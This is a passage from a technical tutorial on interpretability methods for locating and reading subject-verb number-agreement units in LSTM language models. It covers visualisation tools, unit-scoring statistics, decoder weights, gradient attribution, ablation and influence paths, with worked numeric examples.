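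Gates lie between 0 and 1, and the hidden state h and the candidate lie between −1 and 1, so their axes can stay fixed at those ranges. Otherwise the plotting software may stretch a tiny fluctuation to fill the panel. Fixed axes do make some real differences hard to see. Forget gates of 0.97 and 0.99 look alike, yet after ten words the first leaves 74% of the stored value and the second 90%. The cell state c has no fixed limits, because a cell can add to its value at each word. If all units share an axis for c, a unit that ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 looks nearly flat beside one that ranges from −5 to 5. If each unit has its own axis, noise in a nearly inactive unit looks as large as a strong signal. Separate axes with the range printed on each panel are a reasonable compromise.

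Plotting all 1,300 units at fifty small panels to a page takes 26 pages. This is tedious but possible, and it shows what an ordinary unit looks like, which is hard to learn from the few striking plots that get published. Putting all the units in one picture works less well. In *LSTMVis*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) tried a heatmap with a row for each unit and colours for the values. They dropped it partly because people judge colour less accurately than position, and partly because a heatmap draws attention to neighbouring rows, although the order of units in a layer means nothing. They switched to overlaid lines, which became hard to read above about 500 units.

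Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues number units from 1 and put units 651 to 1,300 in the upper layer, while Python indices start at 0. Their unit 776 is therefore at index 125 of the upper layer, and plotting index 126 would show unit 777 instead.

### Coloured text and saturation plots

Line plots need sentences whose words line up. For ordinary running text, Karpathy and colleagues printed the text and coloured each character by tanh(C) for one cell, from red at −1 to blue at +1. They trained their models on *War and Peace* and the Linux source code. Besides the cells for quotation marks and line length, they found cells that switched on inside comments or inside the brackets after an "if", and one whose activation increased with the depth of indentation. During training, the models could learn directly only from dependencies of up to 100 characters, but the quotation cell stayed on through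 a passage of about 230.

This display keeps the surrounding text visible, so the reader can notice a pattern that no template would have tested. It is poor for comparing conditions or judging how large a value is, and the tanh gives cell values of 2 and 3 almost the same colour. For studying number, it is most useful once a candidate unit is known, because colouring a page of Wikipedia by that unit's values quickly shows whether the unit also reacts to dates, lists or names.

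Karpathy and colleagues also devised a plot of all the gates at once. They called a gate left-saturated when its value is below 0.1 and right-saturated when it is above 0.9. Each gate is a dot, with the fraction of the time it is left-saturated on one axis and the fraction it is right-saturated on the other. If, over twenty words, a forget gate is below 0.1 at one word, above 0.9 at sixteen and in between at three, its dot is at 0.05 on the left-saturated axis and 0.80 on the right-saturated axis.

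In their models, several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so those cells kept nearly everything they had stored. No forget gate was below 0.1 all the time, which would have meant a cell without memory. No output gate was permanently open or shut either. In every model they trained, they found that the gates in the lowest layer were seldom saturated, but they could not explain why. In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) drew the same plot for a GRU, a simpler kind of gated network.

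A saturation plot identifies cells that could hold a value for a long time, but it does not show when their gates open and close. A unit that clears its memory at each subject and holds the new value until the verb may appear at the same point in the plot as one that clears its memory at random words. Hupkes and colleagues were sceptical of visual methods in general and compared looking through activations to "searching for a needle in a haystack". They turned to trained classifiers because nobody can inspect every cell on a large number of examples.

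### Lists of top contexts

Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, searched in the opposite direction, from units to contexts. They ran a collection of sentences through a network, recorded every unit's value at every word, and sorted the values for each unit. The words around the highest values are the unit's top contexts. Their network was a pair of GRUs trained on image captions, one to predict the next word and the other to predict features of the image.

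One unit in the next-word GRU was most active in contexts such as "other cars driving" and "with passengers driving", in which a vehicle or its occupants come before a verb of motion. Another responded to possessives, as in "dog sticking his" and "child brushing their". In the image GRU, a unit responded to food, and more strongly to a second food in the same caption. Its activation was moderate after "broccoli", fell during "on a", rose again at "plate" and peaked at "potatoes". Kádár and colleagues found this pattern by plotting the unit's activation across captions chosen from those where it was in the top tenth.

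A list of the words where a unit's activation is highest takes little work to make and requires no hypothesis, but it covers only the extremes. If a unit stores plural as a positive number and singular as a negative one, the highest values come only from plurals, so the list should include the lowest values too. A list of plural nouns also doesn't establish that the unit responds to plurals in general, because there may be thousands of others in the text to which it doesn't respond. One way to check is to draw a random sample of plural nouns from the same text and look at the unit's value for each.

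### LSTMVis and RNNVis

LSTMVis, the tool by Strobelt and colleagues, draws one line per unit across a passage and lets the user select a phrase and a threshold. It picks out the units that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase and, if the user chooses, are below it just before or after. The tool then searches a large text for other stretches where the same units are above the threshold, ranks them by how many of those units they share, and displays the top 50. It can do this with C, h or the gates, and Strobelt and colleagues found C easier to work with.

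In one study, researchers used a tool to find matches for selected phrases in an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on newspaper text. When they selected the beginning of "a very marked improvement", all the matches displayed were other noun phrases, with different words. Selecting "has invited" brought up verb phrases. The researchers stress that the tool cannot confirm a hypothesis, and they separately analysed all the labelled phrases. Noun phrases and verb phrases again formed distinct groups.

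LSTMVis counts a unit as on when its value is above the threshold, so a search with a positive threshold would miss the two number units of Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, which both store their number as a negative value. Loading a second copy of the data with all the signs reversed solves this. Strobelt and colleagues also report that in text they rarely found single units with a clear meaning, apart from those for quotation marks, brackets and commas. This may be partly because their method looks for groups of units that are on together and, unlike the two-by-two sentence design, does not vary one feature at a time.

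RNNVis starts from words. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, define a unit's expected response to a word as the average change in its value when the network reads that word:

s(w) = average of (C_t − C_(t−1)) over all places where word t is w

For LSTMs, the tool uses the cell state, C, because it carries the long-term memory. It then groups units and words together, placing units with similar responses in one block and linking each block to a cloud of the words its units respond to. In an LSTM with 600 units per layer, the units responded similarly to "he" and "she" but very differently to "for". In a smaller LSTM, two units responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", but in opposite directions.

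Averaging over all occurrences of a word lowers the scores of units that hold the subject's number. Suppose such a unit rises by 0.8 when "boys" is a subject and doesn't move when "boys" has another role. If "boys" is a subject in 30% of its occurrences, the expected response is only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. A unit that follows the latest noun responds to "boys" in any role and may well score higher. RNNVis is therefore better at finding units that detect plural nouns than units that hold the subject's number. It can also expose problems in the training data. In a GRU that classified reviews as favourable or unfavourable, the clouds lacked common negative words such as "worst". The cause was a data set with three times as many positive reviews as negative ones, and balancing it raised test accuracy from 88.6% to 91.9%.

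### Software in 2026

Both tools are old. *LSTMVis* needs Python 3.7 or later, according to its GitHub page, and the user has to prepare a few files containing the recorded states, each word's ID number and a dictionary. As of October 2024, its code had last been changed in November 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. *RNNVis* will be harder to revive because it requires TensorFlow 0.12.1, and its GitHub page still has the move to version 1.0 on the to-do list. For coloured text, Ecosyste.ms also lists *textualheatmap*, a small package for Jupyter notebooks.

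Jumelet's diagNNose is closest to what this work needs. It extracts the gates as well as C and h, sets the starting state, and includes the agreement tests of Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues. It dates from 2020 and depends on PyTorch 1.5 or later and its companion library torchtext, so the first thing to check is whether those versions still install together. If they don't, the recording loop is short enough to write from scratch in current PyTorch, and any plotting library can draw the lines. Lakretz and colleagues have published their code and sentences together.

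It helps to check that the model's accuracy matches the published scores before plotting anything. Jumelet ran the same LSTM on the NounPP sentences and got exactly the scores that Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues report. But when Giulianelli and colleagues tested that LSTM on the 2018 English test set of Gulordava and colleagues, its accuracy was about three points below the published figure, even with the public script, and they could not explain the difference. A much larger gap probably means that the starting state, the vocabulary or the loading of the weights is wrong, in which case the curves will be wrong too.

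## Finding candidate units among hundreds

Looking at every unit is the only method that requires no idea of what to look for, and it can work in a small network. Qian, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Analyzing Linguistic Knowledge in Sequential Model of Sentence*, examined LSTM language models with only 64 units. One English unit responded to prepositions that introduce a noun phrase but not to those that belong to a verb, like "in" in "check it in", a distinction few people would have designed a test for. Another unit responded to words such as "a" even when the words of the sentence were shuffled, so it was reacting to the words themselves and not to grammar.

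But Qian and colleagues found it hard to go through every unit even in networks this small. With 1,300 units, a few curves will also separate by chance. It is better to score each unit and plot the twenty or so that score highest. There are several ways to compute the score, and they produce different shortlists.

### Scoring the separation

The simplest score measures how far apart a unit's values are for singular and plural subjects at the last word before the verb. Here are four invented units with two sentences per condition:

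| Unit | SS | SP | PS | PP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.11, −0.09 | −0.11, −0.09 | 0.09, 0.11 | 0.09, 0.11 |
| B | −2, 1 | −1, 2 | −1, 2 | 0, 3 |
| C | −0.8, −0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | −0.8, −0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| D | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3, 5.0 |

One can score them in three ways:

- The difference is the plural mean minus the singular mean.
- The standardised difference, d, divides this by the typical spread within each group, √((variance of singular + variance of plural) / 2).
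- The AUC ("area under the curve") is the share of all singular-plural pairs in which the plural value is higher, with ties counting half.

For unit B, the singular values −2, 1, −1 and 2 have a mean of 0, and the plural values −1, 2, 0 and 3 have a mean of 1. Both groups have a variance of 2.5, so the spread is 1.58 and d is 1/1.58 = 0.63. The plural value is higher in ten of the 4 × 4 = 16 pairs and equal in two, which gives an AUC of 11/16 = 0.69.

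| Unit | Difference | d | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| D | 1.35 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Unit A separates the two groups perfectly, but its values are small, so the raw difference ranks it below B, which is mostly noise. Dividing by the spread corrects this. Unit D also separates the groups perfectly, but a single value of 5.0 inflates its spread and makes d small. The AUC depends only on the order of the values, so it is the safest of the three measures for cell states, which have no fixed limits. An AUC of 0 is as good as 1, since it means the plural value is always lower. Unit C follows the latest noun, so it shows no overall difference between the groups across the four conditions.

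To see how high a score can get by luck, one can swap the labels "singular" and "plural" for a random half of the noun pairs, score all 1,300 units again, and note the highest score. After a hundred such rounds, a real candidate's score with the true labels should beat nearly all of the highest scores. Each swap has to apply to every sentence that contains the noun, because sentences that share a noun are not independent.

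Scoring units one at a time misses information that only a combination of units carries. Suppose one unit's value is the subject's grammatical number plus a large amount that varies from noun to noun, and a second unit's value is that varying amount alone. Neither unit separates singular from plural well, but subtracting the second from the first separates them perfectly.

### Weights of a trained decoder

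A decoder can find such combinations. It is a simple classifier that learns one weight for each unit, so that the weighted sum of the units' values predicts singular or plural. The units with the largest weights, ignoring sign, go on the shortlist. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, searched this way for units that encode parts of speech and other properties in LSTMs. Their decoder minimises

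prediction error + λ₁ × Σ|w| + λ₂ × Σw²

The first penalty pushes most weights towards zero, which keeps the list short. The second stops the decoder from putting all the weight on one of several similar units. If two units are exact copies, the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same predictions and the same first penalty. The second penalty is 1 for the first pair but only 0.5 for the second, so both units stay on the list. Weights also depend on scale. A unit that varies between −0.1 and 0.1 needs ten times the weight of one that varies between −1 and 1, so it helps to divide each unit's values by their standard deviation first.

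Dalvi and colleagues trained a decoder on the units of an English language model, and it identified the part of speech of 92.9% of words. It identified 54.2% when they kept only the top-ranked tenth of units and set the rest to zero, and 18.4% when they kept only the bottom tenth, so the ranking was informative. But a new decoder trained on the bottom tenth alone reached 62.4%. Giving every word its most common part of speech scored 91.6%, which suggests that the decoder could have achieved much of its accuracy by recognising words. A decoder for number can likewise recognise "boys" and "boy", so its test sentences need nouns that were not in its training set.

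A high decoder weight also doesn't show that the model itself uses the unit. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared ways of ranking units in a multilingual Transformer. They shifted the top-ranked units towards their average values for the other grammatical number and counted how often the model then predicted the same word in that number. In the last layer, for Spanish, this happened for 40% of predictions when they shifted 80 units ranked by raw difference in means, and for 23% when they shifted 150 units ranked by decoder weights. The two rankings did about equally well in a middle layer. The difference in means is therefore a reasonable place to start, although a decoder learns from all the units together.

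A decoder is more useful for properties with many values, such as syntactic depth. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues trained one to predict depth from all 1,300 hidden states, and it explained 85% of the variance. They kept the units whose weights were more than three standard deviations from the average (beyond about ±0.24). The decoder can divide weight arbitrarily among similar units, so they silenced the whole group and compared the result with silencing 1,000 random groups of the same size. The drop in performance was clearly greater than chance in the SP condition of NounPP (p < 0.001) and borderline in PS (p = 0.052).

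### Weights to the verbs

For units in the upper layer, one can read part of their effect directly from the model's weights. The model computes a score for each word by multiplying every upper-layer hidden state by an output weight and adding the results. The log of the ratio between two word probabilities is the difference between their scores:

log [P(greets) / P(greet)] = b + Σ_j (w_greets,j − w_greet,j) × h_j

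Here j runs over the 650 upper units and b is a constant. Suppose one unit has a weight difference of −3 and a hidden state of −0.5. It adds 1.5, which multiplies the odds of "greets" by 4.5. If a second unit has a weight difference of −6 but a hidden state of −0.02, it adds only 0.12, which multiplies the odds by 1.13. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the unit's average activity just before the verb.

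Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues plotted the output weights of several units to the singular and plural forms of all their verbs. For units 776 and 988, the weights to singular and plural forms made two separate groups. For units 651 and 1300, which they picked arbitrarily, the weights were mixed. The weights of ten more upper-layer units also made separate groups, and all ten units turned out to track the number of the most recent noun. Plotting output weights can thus narrow 650 units to about a dozen without any test sentences, but it can't distinguish units that hold the subject's number from units that don't.

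Output weights can also be misleading, because "greet" is an infinitive as well as a plural. A unit that becomes active after "to" and raises the probability of infinitives would also have separate groups of weights for singular and plural verb forms, without storing the number of any noun. The method also misses every lower-layer unit, because those have no weights to the output, and any upper-layer unit that affects the verb only by controlling other units' gates.

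### Units that recur in separately trained models

Another approach uses no grammar at all. If several models trained separately all develop a similar unit, that unit is probably useful. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, trained 18 LSTM models with 500 units per layer on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, with three models for each language, and the other three reproduced the English. Each of the three models was trained on a different set of 500,000 sentences. They recorded the values of the top layer of the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, and ranked its units in four ways:

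- Maximum correlation takes a unit's highest correlation with any unit in any other model.
- Minimum correlation finds the best match in each other model and takes the lowest of these correlations.
- Regression measures how well all the units of another model together predict this unit.
- SVCCA, a statistical method for comparing whole layers, ranks directions, which are weighted combinations of units, instead of single units.

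Suppose one unit's best matches in three other models have correlations of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, and another unit's are all 0.6. Ranking by maximum correlation puts the first unit higher, while ranking by minimum correlation puts the second higher. Regression can also find a unit whose information is spread over many units in the other models.

To test the rankings, they set more and more units to zero and measured BLEU, a 100-point score for how closely a translation matches a human one. In an English-Spanish model, erasing the top 50 units under the first three rankings lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 or 3. With SVCCA, erasing five directions lowered it by 15 points. Dalvi and colleagues found a similar contrast between top and bottom units in LSTM language models, measured by perplexity. They also found that rankings that take less computation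 and use a single model, such as ranking units by how much they vary, shared less than 10% of their top 50 units with the cross-model ranking.

Units that recur across models matter, but not necessarily for agreement. Many of the top units that Bau and colleagues found tracked a word's position in the sentence, and others depended almost entirely on which word the model had just read. To look for number units, one could run the NounPP sentences through both models and subtract each unit's average at each position before correlating, which removes anything that depends only on position. This method can still miss a number unit if one model uses a single unit for both singular and plural and the other uses a separate unit for each, because that weakens the correlations.

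### Gradients as an estimate of importance

A gradient measures how much the model's output changes when a unit's value changes very slightly. Let m be the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms. Multiplying the gradient by the unit's value estimates how much of m would disappear if the value went to zero:

score = h × ∂m/∂h

One backward pass through the network gives this score for every unit at every word. For an upper-layer unit at the last word before the verb, the score is exact and equals the output-weight calculation. At earlier words, the effect passes through gates and tanh functions, so the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose m = tanh(3h) and h = 1. Setting h to zero would lower m by 0.995, but the curve is almost flat there, with a gradient of 0.030, so the estimated drop is only 0.030.

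Integrated gradients, a refinement, averages the gradient at many steps between zero and the actual value. Here it gives the correct 0.995, but each step needs another backward pass. Relevance patching (RelP) needs only one backward pass, because it replaces each non-linear operation with a fixed multiplier. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two methods on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a Transformer with about 460,000 units of the kind they studied. RelP did better than integrated gradients with ten steps. The model's preference for the right verb was almost unchanged when they kept the top 200 or so units intact and fixed all the others at their averages.

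Yao and colleagues treat RelP scores as a "hypothesis generator" and then test the candidate units by changing their values. In the Transformer Pythia-1b, they narrowed the main route for agreement to 18 units and one attention head. Gradients make such searches practical, because testing several hundred thousand units one by one would take far too long. With 1,300 units, researchers can silence each one in turn instead of estimating its effect.

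### Silencing each unit in turn

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues tested each unit in the two-layer English model of Gulordava and colleagues. They fixed one unit's activation at zero, measured the model's accuracy on the seven sentence patterns and the corpus set, then restored the unit and moved on to the next. This took 1,300 ablations, which meant running the model on about 14 million sentences for the patterns alone.

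Units 776 and 988, both in the upper layer, stood out. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a dash where the loss was under 10%.

| Pattern | Condition | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoAdv | S | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| CoAdv | P | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| NamePP | PS | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| NounPP | SP | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| NounPP | PS | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| NounPP | PP | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
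| NounPPAdv | SP | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| NounPPAdv | PS | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| Corpus set | mixed | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Both units had dashes in all the other conditions: Simple, Adv and 2Adv with either number, SS in all three patterns with a second noun, and PP in NounPPAdv. No other unit consistently brought accuracy near chance in the incongruent conditions.

Silencing unit 776 hurt performance only on sentences with plural subjects, and silencing unit 988 hurt it only on sentences with singular subjects, so the researchers named them the plural and singular units. The two units' gate curves fit these roles.

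Removing unit 776 lowers accuracy even without an attractor. In CoAdv, which has no second noun, accuracy with a plural subject fell by 20 points. In the PP condition of NounPP, where the latest noun has the same number as the subject, it fell from 99.0% to 78.3%. Distance alone seems to make the model depend on unit 776. When a name followed a plural subject, accuracy without the unit was 39.9%, well below chance, so the model usually chose the singular verb.

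Silencing any single unit did not substantially reduce accuracy on sentences with at most two words between subject and verb and no second noun, because other units also carry number over short distances. The scan of single units had missed ten units that track the number of the latest noun. When the researchers silenced all ten together, accuracy on these easy sentences fell significantly more than it did with 1,000 random groups of ten (p < 0.01).

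### What a single ablation can miss

Suppose two units each add 2 to the log odds of the right verb and an attractor subtracts 1:

| Units silenced | Log odds of the right verb | Choice | Right form's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 | right | 95% |
| one | 2 − 1 = 1 | right | 73% |
| both | −1 | wrong | 27% |

Silencing either unit leaves accuracy unchanged, so a scan that measures only accuracy would miss both. The right form's share of the two forms' combined probability does fall, from 95% to 73%, so that share is a better score for ranking units.

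Ablating one component of a Transformer can also change how others behave. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers silenced one attention layer, another compensated by increasing its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that such compensation is imperfect and noisy, but it can still hide a component's importance. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes part of this apparent repair to components that already counteract the silenced one in the intact model and do so less when its effect is reduced. An LSTM could compensate too, since its units affect one another's gates. A small drop after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a unit is unimportant.

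Setting a unit to zero can give a misleading picture of what it does. A hypothetical unit might hold −0.9 after a singular subject and 0 after a plural one. Setting it to zero changes nothing in plural sentences but gives singular sentences the value that normally means plural. The unit then appears to matter only for singular subjects, although the model uses the difference between the two values in both cases. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. It lists as alternatives the unit's average value, its value from a different sentence, and the constant that harms the model least. None of these is entirely safe, because almost any change to one component creates a combination of values that the model would practically never encounter in normal use, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out.

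The values used to replace the units' activations can greatly affect the result. When Antverg and Belinkov set the 50 top-ranked units for Spanish gender to zero, the model never switched a word to the other gender. When they shifted the same units towards the other gender's average, the model switched the word's gender in 37% of cases.

Yao and colleagues use two replacements for each group of units, the average and the value from a twin sentence whose subject has the other number. Let G be the log odds of the singular verb form over the plural one, averaged over sentences:

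Necessity = (G_singular − G_average) / G_singular

Sufficiency = (G_singular − G_swapped) / (G_singular − G_plural)

G_singular and G_plural are the values of G when the intact model reads each sentence and its twin. G_average and G_swapped are the values when the model reads the singular sentence with the units' values replaced. If G is 3 after singular subjects and −3 after plural ones, and average values reduce the 3 to 1.2, necessity is 1.8/3 = 60%. If swapped values reduce the 3 to −0.6, sufficiency is 3.6/6 = 60%, and the model now prefers the plural verb. Swapping avoids the problem with setting units to zero, because each inserted value is one the unit really takes after a plural subject.

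Some units have a large effect only when they are removed together. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six units in Llama 3.1 8B that raise the probability of words beginning with a vowel after "an". They kept these six and four units that are active on most text, silenced all the others in the same six layers, and then removed one or more of the six. They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. It was 0.06 with all six units in place and 0.06 or 0.07 with any one removed. Removing two particular units raised it to 0.65, removing a third as well raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. In another group, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single unit raised it from 0.05 to 7.37.

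Testing every combination is impossible, since 1,300 units form 844,350 pairs and about 365 million groups of three. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues use a shortcut that they call top-k ablation:

1. Silence each unit alone and rank all 1,300 by the damage.
2. Silence the top unit, then the top two together, and so on up to ten.
3. Measure accuracy after each step.

This needs only ten measurements after the scan, or nine if one reuses the scan's result for the top unit. It shows how many units must be removed to bring the model's accuracy down to chance, which in their Italian models was fewer than four for plural subjects with a singular attractor. It can still miss two units that fully replace each other, because removing either one alone does no damage, so both rank at the bottom. Ranking by probability share instead of accuracy would find some of these, and starting from separation scores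 or output weights would find others.

Larger groups also need a comparison with random groups, because removing many units hurts performance on almost any task. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports ablations in large language models scored on BLiMP, a broad test of grammar. Silencing the 0.5% of units most responsive to grammar lowered accuracy by 5.3%, compared with 1.0% for random units. With 5% of units silenced, the losses were 15.2% and 12.7%, so most of the damage no longer depended on which units were silenced.

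### Following influence along paths

Ablation shows what the model can do without a unit, but not how number gets from the subject to the verb in the intact model. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, traced this in the same model and on sentences from the same set. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Average the input vectors for "boy" and "boys" to get a subject with no particular number.
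2. Move gradually from this neutral vector to the real one and average the gradients along the way, as in integrated gradients.
3. Use these gradients to measure how much the subject's number adds to the score of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one.
4. Split the total among all possible routes through the gates, cells and hidden states.

The last step uses the chain rule of calculus. A route's influence is the product of the gradients along its connections, so a weak connection anywhere makes it small. If a route has three connections with gradients of 0.5, 0.8 and 2, its influence is 0.8. The total influence is the sum over all routes.

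At the level of whole layers of gates, a Simple sentence has 16 routes, a NounPP sentence 6,946 and a NounPPAdv sentence 41,561. The same kind of route carried the most positive influence in every condition that Lu and colleagues report. On this route, the subject's number enters the lower layer through its candidate and cell, passes through the hidden state to the candidate of the upper layer, and enters the upper cell. It stays in that cell from word to word and leaves through the hidden state just before the verb. This route carried 33% to 47% of all positive influence in Simple sentences and 5% to 10% in NounPP, where an equal split would give each route about 0.014%. The other NounPP routes together still carried at least 90% of the positive influence.

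They then divided the part of the route inside the upper layer's cells among that layer's 650 units. Units 776 and 988 (indices 125 and 337 of the upper layer) had far more influence than the rest. A gradient-based method had found the same pair as ablation, so the pair is much less likely to be an artefact of setting units to zero.

But the two methods disagree: both units had high influence for singular and plural subjects alike, whereas ablating each unit mattered for only one number. Lu and colleagues suggest that zero may not be a neutral value for these units, as with the made-up unit that holds −0.9 or 0. The influence result is a good reason not to take the names "singular unit" and "plural unit" too literally.

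The other disagreement concerns easy sentences. Units 776 and 988 both had high influence even when the verb came right after the subject, though silencing either one did no harm there. Silencing the ten other number units together did reduce accuracy on easy sentences, so Lu and colleagues go too far in concluding that 776 and 988 are the only units important for short distances. A better explanation is that both units contribute in these sentences, but the model can manage when either one is silenced.

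The test of the main route fixed the gates and candidates outside it at their average values. The table shows percentage accuracy on NounPP.

| What the researchers left varying | SP | PS | All four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 74 | 80 | 87 |
| Only the subject's main route | 75 | 69 | 70 |
| Everything except the subject's main route | 36 | 24 | 51 |
| Everything except the second noun's main route | 94 | 92 | 93 |

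Without the subject's main route, accuracy fell to chance overall and well below it when the second noun was an attractor. Blocking the same kind of route from the second noun raised accuracy. The attractor therefore seems to add its own influence in the opposite direction rather than erase the subject's number. The main route alone gave only 70% accuracy, so the model needs some of the other routes too. The intact model scored lower here than in the ablation study, so the differences between rows are more reliable than the individual scores.

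Influence paths are the most informative of these methods, but the number of paths grows exponentially with sentence length. For a first search of 1,300 units, the separation score and the output weights take minutes, and the ablation scan takes somewhat longer. A sensible shortlist combines the top ten or twenty units from each of these three methods. Units don't need to appear on all three lists, because a unit may rank low in the ablation scan if another unit can do the same job, and lower-layer units have no output weights.

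## Reading the gates and cell of a number unit

To explain how a unit keeps the subject's number across an attractor, one has to read its gates word by word and compare their values with those the LSTM equations require. A high score in the candidate search shows only that the unit's value depends on the subject's number, or that the model's accuracy depends on the unit.

### What the gates have to do

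In "the boy near the cars greets", the subject is singular and the attractor plural. For one cell to carry the number of "boy" to the verb, the equation C_t = f_t × C_(t−1) + i_t × c_t makes these demands:

1. At "boy", the input gate opens and lets in a candidate that marks the noun as singular.
2. At the same word, the forget gate drops to near 0, which clears whatever the cell held before.
3. From "near" to "cars", the input gate stays near 0 and keeps the number of "cars" out.
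4. Over the same words, the forget gate stays near 1 and preserves the stored value.
5. At "cars", the output gate opens, because the model predicts the verb from the hidden states at the last word before it.

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues drew this pattern as an ideal to compare with the real units. In their version for a singular unit, the input gate opens at "boy" but stays shut at "boys", so a plural subject leaves the cell near zero. They left parts of the ideal curves blank where the task does not require a particular value. For example, the output gate may well open at "boy", since a verb could come next, so an open gate there does not count against the unit.

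The following numbers are invented. The cell starts with 0.50 left over from earlier text, and negative values mean singular.

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | C | Output gate | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| boy | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.95 | −0.88 | 0.10 | −0.07 |
| near | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.86 | 0.10 | −0.07 |
| the | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.20 | −0.84 | 0.10 | −0.07 |
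| cars | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.95 | −0.80 | 0.95 | −0.63 |
| greets | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.07 | 0.10 | −0.01 |

At "boy", C is 0.05 × 0.46 + 0.95 × (−0.95) = −0.88. At "cars", the candidate is strongly plural, but only 2% of it enters the cell. In "the boys near the car", the input gate would stay at 0.05 at "boys". With candidates of 0.95 for "boys" and −0.95 for "car", C would be 0.06 and h would be 0.05 at the last word before the verb. At that word, h would differ by 0.68 between the two sentences.

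Changing one gate at a time in the same example shows what each demand contributes:

| Change | C at "cars" | h at "cars" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.80 | −0.63 |
| Forget gate at 0.98 at "boy" | −0.40 | −0.36 |
| Forget gate at 0.50 from "near" to "cars" | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| Input gate at 0.95 at "cars" | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Output gate at 0.10 at "cars" | −0.80 | −0.07 |

The last three faults all leave h close to zero, so they look the same in a plot of h just before the verb. They differ in the plot of the cell state, which fades from word to word if the forget gate is leaky, jumps at the attractor if the input gate is open, and looks the same as in a working unit if the output gate is closed.

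The input gate is easy to misread on its own, because the amount added to the cell is the gate times the candidate. If the input gate at "near" were 0.30 instead of 0.05, it would add 0.03 to the cell instead of 0.005, which hardly matters because the candidate there is small. At "cars", where the candidate is large, the same gate value would change the cell by 0.285 and cancel a third of the stored singular signal.

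### The measured curves of units 988 and 776

Units 988 and 776 are the pair that stood out when Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues silenced each unit in turn. Their measured curves, averaged over the sentences of each NounPP condition, follow the ideal pattern closely. The cell separates singular from plural at the subject, and the gap lasts past the attractor to the verb. The two units have mirrored roles:

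| Unit | Singular subject | Plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| 988 ("singular unit") | input gate opens, C becomes negative | C stays near zero |
| 776 ("plural unit") | C stays near zero | input gate opens, C becomes negative |

*What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* (Lakretz, Dehaene and King, 2020) describes the same pattern in sentences where a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. When the subject is singular, the singular unit is active up to the verb while the plural unit's activity stays around zero, and the reverse holds when the subject is plural.

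The curves also explain why silencing each unit harmed agreement for only one number. Like the made-up unit that holds −0.9 or 0, each unit is already near zero after subjects of one number, so setting it to zero there changes almost nothing. The match between the curves and the ablations therefore supports the names "singular" and "plural" less strongly than Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues suggest.

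Just before the verb, the average cell value of unit 988 after a singular subject is below −1, which does not follow from the ideal pattern. A single write to an emptied cell cannot produce such a value, because the candidate lies between −1 and 1 and the input gate is below 1. Either the forget gate leaves some negative content in the cell at the subject, or later words push the value further down. For example, a cell value of −0.95 after "boy" would reach −1.13 at "near" if the forget gate kept all of it and the input gate let in 30% of a candidate of −0.60.

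Such an addition is possible because the input gates of both units do not close completely after the subject; at the next word, their values are lower but not zero. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues mention this as the only departure from the ideal and suggest that it may help with compound nouns. In "the car keys are", the verb agrees with "keys", so a unit whose input gate closed completely right after "car" would store the wrong number. After a simple noun like "boy", the next word is not another noun, so a short delay in closing the gate does no harm.

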